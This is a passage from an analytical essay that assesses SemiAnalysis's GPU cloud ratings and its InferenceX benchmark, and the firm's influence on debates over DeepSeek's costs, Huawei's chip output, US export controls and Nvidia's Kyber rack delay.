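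The share of providers with a medal fell from 44 to 25 percent, but GPU clouds did not necessarily get worse. The ratings are relative, as SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* explains, so a cloud that stays the same can lose its medal when others improve. Nanos and colleagues also said they had raised their standards. Buyers can use the tiers to compare clouds in the same edition, but the standard for Bronze changed between 2025 and 2026.

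Readers also cannot work out a rating from the published criteria, because SemiAnalysis lists dozens of questions under the ten headings without giving their weights. Google Cloud matched CoreWeave's time for installing PyTorch but finished two tiers lower in version 2.0. There may well have been good reasons for this, and the written reviews give some, but two careful people could choose different tiers from the same results.

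Under SemiAnalysis's criteria, lower prices are generally better for users if quality is the same. Yet SemiAnalysis also writes that Platinum members can charge more than their competitors, and it cites CoreWeave's premium of roughly 10 to 15 percent per GPU-hour as a sign of quality. A premium suggests that customers value something about the service, but it could also mean that the provider has chips when others have none. Nanos and colleagues described GPU supply in the September 2026 market as having "gone to zero".

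The partnerships criterion includes whether Nvidia or AMD has invested in the provider. This makes some sense because an investor may help a cloud get new chips early. But a chipmaker's investment is little evidence that the network works, and the criterion gives Nvidia, which supplies most of the rated clouds, a small influence on their rankings.

### What a five-day test can find

SemiAnalysis sent its list of criteria to the providers on August 6, 2025, and stopped testing on September 15. In that time, a few providers installed Slurm, a standard program for scheduling jobs, for the first time about a week before handing over their clusters. Others rushed to patch security holes they had just learned about. Nanos and colleagues marked down providers that caused long delays, and asked customers which services were in use. A hurried improvement benefits customers if the provider maintains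 it, but otherwise they get worse service than the rating indicated.

By 2026, a small market had formed to help cloud providers prepare for the ratings. vCluster, which sells software to these providers, offered a guide to reaching Gold "in 90 Days".

Reliability is harder to test than setup. Each test lasted about five days, and Nanos and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure "reliability at scale over time". SemiAnalysis later assumed that a Gold cloud has one failure for every 25,000 hours of GPU use, and a Silver neocloud one for every 15,000. If the test cluster has 64 GPUs, it accumulates 7,680 GPU-hours in five days, so a tester should expect about 0.3 failures on the Gold cloud and 0.5 on the Silver one. If failures are random, the chance of seeing none is 74 percent for Gold and 60 percent for Silver, so the test would usually be unable to tell them apart.

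Those assumptions come from *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), the article published with version 2.1 on April 20. The new version added a handful of providers without retesting the rest. The article mainly examined whether using a higher-tier provider saves money. For a large training run on 5,184 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, with every provider charging $4 per GPU-hour, Nanos and colleagues calculated that a Silver neocloud would cost 15 percent more overall than a Gold one. The main reason was interruptions, which would add 21 percent to the Silver cloud's cost but only 6 percent to the Gold cloud's. For inference on single servers, the difference was under 1 percent, since the system can send requests to another machine.

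The calculation helps show which kinds of work need a reliable cloud. It is weak evidence that Gold clouds are more reliable, because that was one of its inputs. Nanos and colleagues assumed that Silver clouds fail more often and take an hour to notice a failure and another hour to repair it, compared with 15 minutes for each on Gold. They based these values on tests and interviews, and asked customers to send real failure records.

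The Gold customer in the comparison also has better software. In the large training run, it uses the commercial program TorchPass to move work off a failing machine, while the Silver customer restarts from the last saved copy. SemiAnalysis tested TorchPass on Google's cloud, so it is not exclusive to Gold neoclouds, and a Silver customer could presumably buy it too. Some of the 15 percent therefore reflects the customer's choice of software.

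Scott (2026) reports in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* that, for version 3.0, SemiAnalysis deliberately injected a fault into a rack of Nvidia chips at Nebius. The system flagged the fault immediately and restored the affected server without human help in 8 hours and 40 minutes. Other racks of the same type needed someone to step in. Injecting a fault is a much better use of a few days than waiting for something to break. It shows how a cloud recovers, but data on how often failures occur still has to come from customers' records.

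### Who gains from a high rating

In the seven months after version 1.0 of SemiAnalysis's ratings, the highest-rated neoclouds signed contracts for almost $400 billion of future work. Nanos and colleagues cited this as evidence that the ratings matter to people who buy computing.

This is weak support because the ratings favor large providers: "availability" includes how many GPUs a provider has and its experience with large clusters. Large providers win large contracts with or without ratings. A few AI labs can account for a very large total, and they can test clusters themselves. A better check would compare clouds of similar size with different ratings, or look at whether a cloud's sales changed after its rating changed.

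The firm's later judgments also show that commercial success did not always go with high service quality. According to Scott, late in 2026 Patel named CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Fluidstack as four neoclouds that had broken through. "They're worth tens of billions of dollars now," he said. By then two of the four were rated Platinum, but Crusoe had dropped to Bronze and Fluidstack had no medal.

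The rated companies value their ratings. Together AI (2025) announced its Gold rating the day after version 1.0 came out, and Fluidstack (2025) announced its own the day version 2.0 came out. Together AI has since slipped to Silver. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* is a marketing page that includes a conversation between Patel and CoreWeave's chief technology officer. SemiAnalysis also collects praise from the industry in *ClusterMAX™ Quotes*, including an endorsement from the chief executive of Supermicro, which sells servers to GPU clouds. Such quotes are evidence that the industry pays attention to the ratings, but a buyer can learn very little from them about the ratings' accuracy.

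Cloud operators are also among the customers for SemiAnalysis's cost model, so the firm can receive money from a company it rates. At the top of the first ClusterMAX article, Patel and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis had prepared the ratings independently and that no part of what clients pay, directly or indirectly, is related to a particular rating or comment. This statement clearly denies that anyone can buy a tier, but it does not identify which rated clouds are clients or cover Patel's own investments.

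Scott reports that Patel has disclosed a personal stake in Fluidstack, but doesn't give its size or date. Fluidstack entered ClusterMAX in version 2.0 with a Gold rating, and only six providers were rated Gold or higher. If Patel already held the stake, his staff were rating a company whose success would profit him.

Some evidence counts against favouritism. Patel was also an early investor in Prime Intellect, which *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists as Bronze in the same edition, and Fluidstack lost its Gold rating ten months later. But Bronze is still a recommendation, and two companies are too few to settle the question. Because the criteria have no published weights, outsiders can't check whether Fluidstack's test results earned it Gold. Naming any financial interest next to each rating would at least let readers judge for themselves.

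### InferenceX

The AMD test had shown how quickly a benchmark goes out of date. The MI300X lost on the Llama models with AMD's late November 2024 build but won with the December 21 build. The follow-up on inference took six months, and *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that the winner depended on the task.

SemiAnalysis launched InferenceX, then called InferenceMAX, in October 2025. The benchmark runs popular open models on each type of chip every day, with current software, and publishes the results. The configurations are public too, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat a run or object to a setting. The first version covered seven products, four from Nvidia and three from AMD.

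InferenceX reports a curve for each chip, because a server can answer a few users quickly or many users slowly. Each time a GPU reads the model from memory, it can use that reading to produce the next token for many users at once. Adding users therefore raises the total output, but each of them waits longer for the next token. For example, take a server that costs $24 an hour:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
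|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | $4.44 |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | $0.83 |

(These numbers are invented.) A company selling a fast coding assistant would care about the first row, and one summarising documents overnight would care about the second. The curves of two chips can cross, so each is cheaper at some speeds. At the launch, SemiAnalysis reported that AMD's chips did better than Nvidia's of the same generation at some speeds and on some models, and worse at others. A company that advertises a single point on the curve can pick one where its chip compares well.

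Companies with a stake in the results, including chipmakers and cloud providers, lend the machines. A lender can make sure its hardware is in perfect condition and help tune the software, so the results may be better than an ordinary customer would get. Publishing the configurations reduces this problem, since a rival can see an unusual setting and complain, but it doesn't show whether the lender picked its best machine.

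At the launch SemiAnalysis planned to add Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips within two months, but it took much longer. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, November 27, 2026) reported that TPUs and Trainium 3 were live on InferenceX, and that both matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 at some points on the cost of producing tokens. Outsiders who can get the chips can rerun the speed tests behind that comparison. The costs also depend on SemiAnalysis's estimates of what each system costs to own, and SemiAnalysis sells the full model behind those estimates.

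## How investors, AI labs and governments used its findings, 2024 to 2026

Investors, officials and forecasters quote SemiAnalysis's estimates of chip fleets and factory output, often because nobody else has published any. It is much easier to find these citations than to show that one of them changed a decision.

### What DeepSeek spent

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion of market value. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. News reports said DeepSeek had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, for $6 million. Investors reasoned that labs would need far fewer chips if AI was that cheap to build.

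The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It said this cost covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

Four days after the crash, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of the whole operation in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs.

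| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run, at rental prices | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| GPU purchases over the company's history | more than $500 million | SemiAnalysis |
| All servers | about $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| Operating the clusters | $944 million | SemiAnalysis |

Most of the gap comes from counting different things. V3's training run used 2,048 GPUs for about 57 days. SemiAnalysis's totals imply a price of roughly $32,000 per GPU, so buying those 2,048 would have cost about $65 million, 12 times the rental figure. DeepSeek could have kept using them afterwards. The other GPUs served users, ran the fund's trading models and tested ideas, many of which presumably failed. One idea that worked was multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory needed to keep track of a conversation by about 93 percent. Patel and colleagues say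 a team took several months to develop it.

SemiAnalysis fairly criticized the $6 million headlines as wrong, but DeepSeek itself had described the number accurately. The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either, since it pays for machines that DeepSeek shares with a hedge fund and can use for many models.

The chip count is also easy to misread. Of about 50,000 chips, SemiAnalysis listed about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were apparently mostly H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market with about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed. If so, the whole fleet had the computing power of about 24,500 H100s. A week before the article, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had said on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Patel had posted the figure of 50,000 Hoppers in November 2024, so Wang may have been repeating that figure but naming the wrong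 chip.

Nvidia disputed part of the count in June 2025, saying its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia knows its sales better than anyone, but it also had a reason to say this, because a Chinese lab with 10,000 H100s would strengthen the case for tighter export controls. SemiAnalysis referred readers to its paid accelerator model for more detail on the chips.

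Another of the article's claims, that DeepSeek was serving its models at cost to win customers and making no money, looks weaker. About a month after Patel and colleagues made it, DeepSeek published figures for one day of service. Renting the GPUs would have cost $87,072, and charging R1's full price for every token would have brought in $562,027. Actual revenue was much lower because the app was free and some paid usage was discounted. Still, if those figures are right, R1's list price was several times the cost of running it.

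Investors cared most about whether cheaper models would leave the world with too many chips. SemiAnalysis argued, correctly, that they would not, and said that DeepSeek's models had already raised demand for H100s and H200s. Eighteen months later, NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double the year before, and said that short supply was limiting its growth (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). But many other people made the same argument in January 2025, and the article appeared too late to affect the crash.

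### From a chip count to a policy argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the figure of 50,000 Hoppers in an essay on export controls two days after the crash. He cautioned that the figure was only reported and might not be true. If it was true, he argued, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American labs, and its success was no reason to give up on the controls. Amodei already favoured strict controls, so the estimate strengthened his argument but probably didn't change his mind.

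In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' select committee on China cited SemiAnalysis in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which recommended tighter controls. The committee counted 60,000 chips because it included the 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer had bought in 2021. The day before the report came out, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to sell H20s to China, so the report can't have caused that month's most important new restriction. Officials may have read SemiAnalysis directly, but the committee's citation isn't evidence that they did.

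### Huawei's factories

SemiAnalysis was writing about the controls long before DeepSeek became famous. The US first restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022. Eleven months later, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) said the controls were clearly failing. Huawei had just released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. The think tank CSIS reported that the phone had raised the same doubt among national security officials in Washington, while Chinese state media celebrated it as proof that sanctions didn't work.

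SemiAnalysis wanted US export controls to work. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) argued that computing power is the only main input to powerful AI whose spread the US can stop. They described a network of chip factories, or fabs, that Huawei was using to get around the sanctions. The sanctions were weak because the US often applied them to particular companies and sites. In Shanghai, an enclosed bridge for carrying wafers connected a sanctioned SMIC fab to an unsanctioned one. A supplier could legally ship a machine to the unsanctioned fab, even though the two could operate as a single plant.

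On December 2, 2024, five weeks after SemiAnalysis's article, the US Commerce Department added 140 names to its list of restricted companies. They included SwaySure and Pensun, two of the three little-known chipmakers that *Huawei's shadow fabs* (DIGITIMES, 2025) covered in detail. The article probably added, at most, some detail and public pressure to a case the government was already preparing. The main American chip industry association had warned in August 2023 that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs, and a rule with 140 names takes more than five weeks to write.

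Companies that sell chipmaking machines opposed tighter rules, arguing that they would lose sales and China would learn to build its own equipment. SemiAnalysis accused them of crying wolf in an article's subtitle. Later evidence partly supports the companies. An article in the policy journal American Affairs projected that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could probably get half its tools from domestic makers, which would have been inconceivable in 2022. But China was already trying to replace foreign tools before the controls, so some of this would have happened anyway.

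The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the dispute to the rest of the world. The rule capped exports of AI chips to most countries, exempted close allies, and gave large American cloud companies an easier way to build abroad. SemiAnalysis subtitled its article on the rule that week "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears", expecting Microsoft to gain and Oracle to lose. Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and Oracle also attacked it. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Their opposition is a more obvious influence on that decision than anything SemiAnalysis wrote.

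### How many chips can Huawei make?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. That September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei could ship more accelerators in a year than the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made processors for, because it had a stockpile of finished processors, called a "die bank". TSMC had made many of them for an intermediary.

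The stockpile is useful only as long as Huawei can get high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SemiAnalysis identified as the bottleneck. It estimated that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each Huawei Ascend 910C needs eight, so that is enough for about 250,000 chips, plus whatever Huawei could make with HBM it had already stored. The bottleneck matters more to a government than the exact total, because it means restricting memory and the machines that make it would limit Huawei more than another rule about processors.

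The part about TSMC has outside support from the research firm TechInsights, which also reported that TSMC had manufactured Huawei designs through a third party. According to American Affairs, China's commerce ministry put TechInsights on its list of "unreliable entities" for that report. The memory estimate is harder to check, since neither CXMT nor Huawei has any reason to help verify it.

Nvidia disagrees that the controls should be tightened. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that they had failed, because they took away much of Nvidia's Chinese market and encouraged local rivals. By August 2026 chips for customers in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue, or under $890 million, and the company left them out of its forecasts. Whether this is a success for the controls depends on how many accelerators Huawei can supply instead, so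 supporters and critics both need an estimate like SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis has argued for years for policies that reduce Nvidia's sales, even though Nvidia is one of its customers.

### When forecasters share a source

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, projects the size of future training clusters from the one that trained GPT-4. He put that cluster at about 25,000 A100s, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, citing SemiAnalysis, JP Morgan and others. He projected tenfold growth every two years, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s in 2030.

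If GPT-4 had needed twice as many chips as SemiAnalysis estimated, every projected cluster would also be twice as large. But with growth this fast, that error would shift the projected dates by only about seven months, so the argument depends much more on the growth rate than on SemiAnalysis's count. A policy that sets a limit at a particular number of chips would be far more sensitive to the same error.

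Naming several sources makes an estimate look more reliable than it may be. SemiAnalysis had published the figure of 25,000 A100s in its July 2023 article on GPT-4, and JP Morgan could have taken it from there. If five analysts estimate a number independently, each with a typical error of 30 percent, their average will typically be off by about 13 percent. If four of them copy the fifth, all five will agree, but the average will still typically be off by 30 percent. A reader who sees only that the estimates agree can't tell whether they were made independently.

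### The Kyber report

The same thing happens faster with news. On the morning of July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote in six posts on X that Nvidia had delayed its Kyber rack by more than a year, to 2028. Kyber joins 144 GPUs into one machine, twice as many as Nvidia's current Oberon racks. Nvidia had planned it for the Rubin Ultra generation in 2027, and Huang had shown Kyber on stage in March.

SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, a circuit board in the middle of the rack. Computing trays plug into one side and switches plug into the other at right angles, an arrangement that avoids more than 20,000 copper cables. Wallstreetcn reported that the board has 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, with lines no wider than 25 micrometres. SemiAnalysis said Nvidia had also dropped a substitute that placed two Oberon racks back to back, because cloud companies objected to the odd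 design and the work of running it. The firm also said Nvidia had cancelled the larger version of the Rubin Ultra chip and kept one with about half the performance.

Suppliers' shares fell within hours. Quartz (2026) reported losses of 18 percent for Kingboard Laminates in Hong Kong, 11 percent for Samsung Electro-Mechanics, 10 percent for Taiwan's Elite Material and as much as 10 percent for Japan's Ibiden. Nvidia's shares barely moved before the US market opened. A broker at NH Investment & Securities in Seoul told Bloomberg that the report created an opportunity for rival AI platforms, a point SemiAnalysis had made in its posts about AMD and Google.

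The report almost certainly set off the fall, because the losses were concentrated in companies that make circuit boards and their materials, but it is less clear that it explains the size of the fall. Kingboard's shares had risen by more than 470 percent that year and were still up by about 370 percent afterwards, and analysts quoted by The Decoder attributed the fall mostly to profit-taking. Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026) attributed the next day's losses instead to doubts about whether spending on AI could keep growing.

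Most of the coverage repeated a single source, and some of it introduced mistakes. Quartz wrote that a still larger system, NVL576, would connect eight Kyber racks, but those hold 144 GPUs each, which would make 1,152. SemiAnalysis had written that the system would connect eight Oberon racks of 72 GPUs each, which makes 576.

Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) pointed out that this could mean the original plan or one that Nvidia had already changed. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) reported that supply-chain sources in Taiwan thought a delay was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip plans or its dominance, which leaves open whether there was a delay. Nine days after the posts, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, the generation before Rubin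 Ultra, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that he did not address Kyber.

Nobody mentioned Kyber on Nvidia's August earnings call either, even when an analyst asked about the years after Vera Rubin. Huang said the vast majority of datacenters would use the 72-GPU version of Vera Rubin. This fits SemiAnalysis's prediction that Nvidia would sell more Oberon racks, but he was comparing that version with an add-on for very fast inference, so his remark is weak evidence about Kyber. Whether Nvidia ships the Kyber rack in 2027 will test the prediction more directly.

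AMD gave a more useful denial when SemiAnalysis reported delays to its MI455X accelerator. In Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*, the company said that Helios, the rack built around the chip, was on target for the second half of 2026. This commits AMD to a date but not a quantity. If AMD shipped its first racks on time but most customers waited until 2027, both its statement and SemiAnalysis's report could be correct.

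### Who hears first

A fund that had sold $10 million of Kingboard shares short the evening before the Kyber posts could have made up to $1.8 million the next day. SemiAnalysis sells research to funds like this through Core Research. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) opened with an advertisement for an analyst to work on Core Research. If clients learn of a delay first, they can trade against people who don't know about it yet.

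There is no public evidence that any client had the Kyber findings early. Posting them on X before the market opened gave everyone the same chance to read them, unless SemiAnalysis had already sent them to customers. Selling research to some investors first is normal and generally legal in the US, as long as the information doesn't come from someone who broke a duty to keep it secret. That condition matters for SemiAnalysis because it learns about unannounced products from people in the supply chain.

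Other publishers of market-moving data have faced the same complaint. Thomson Reuters sold some traders a US consumer confidence survey two seconds before its other clients received it, until it suspended the practice in 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general. A survey comes out at a fixed time, so a head start is easy to define and ban. But SemiAnalysis develops its findings over weeks of calls and model updates, so a client who asks the right question may learn most of the answer before the firm writes the post.
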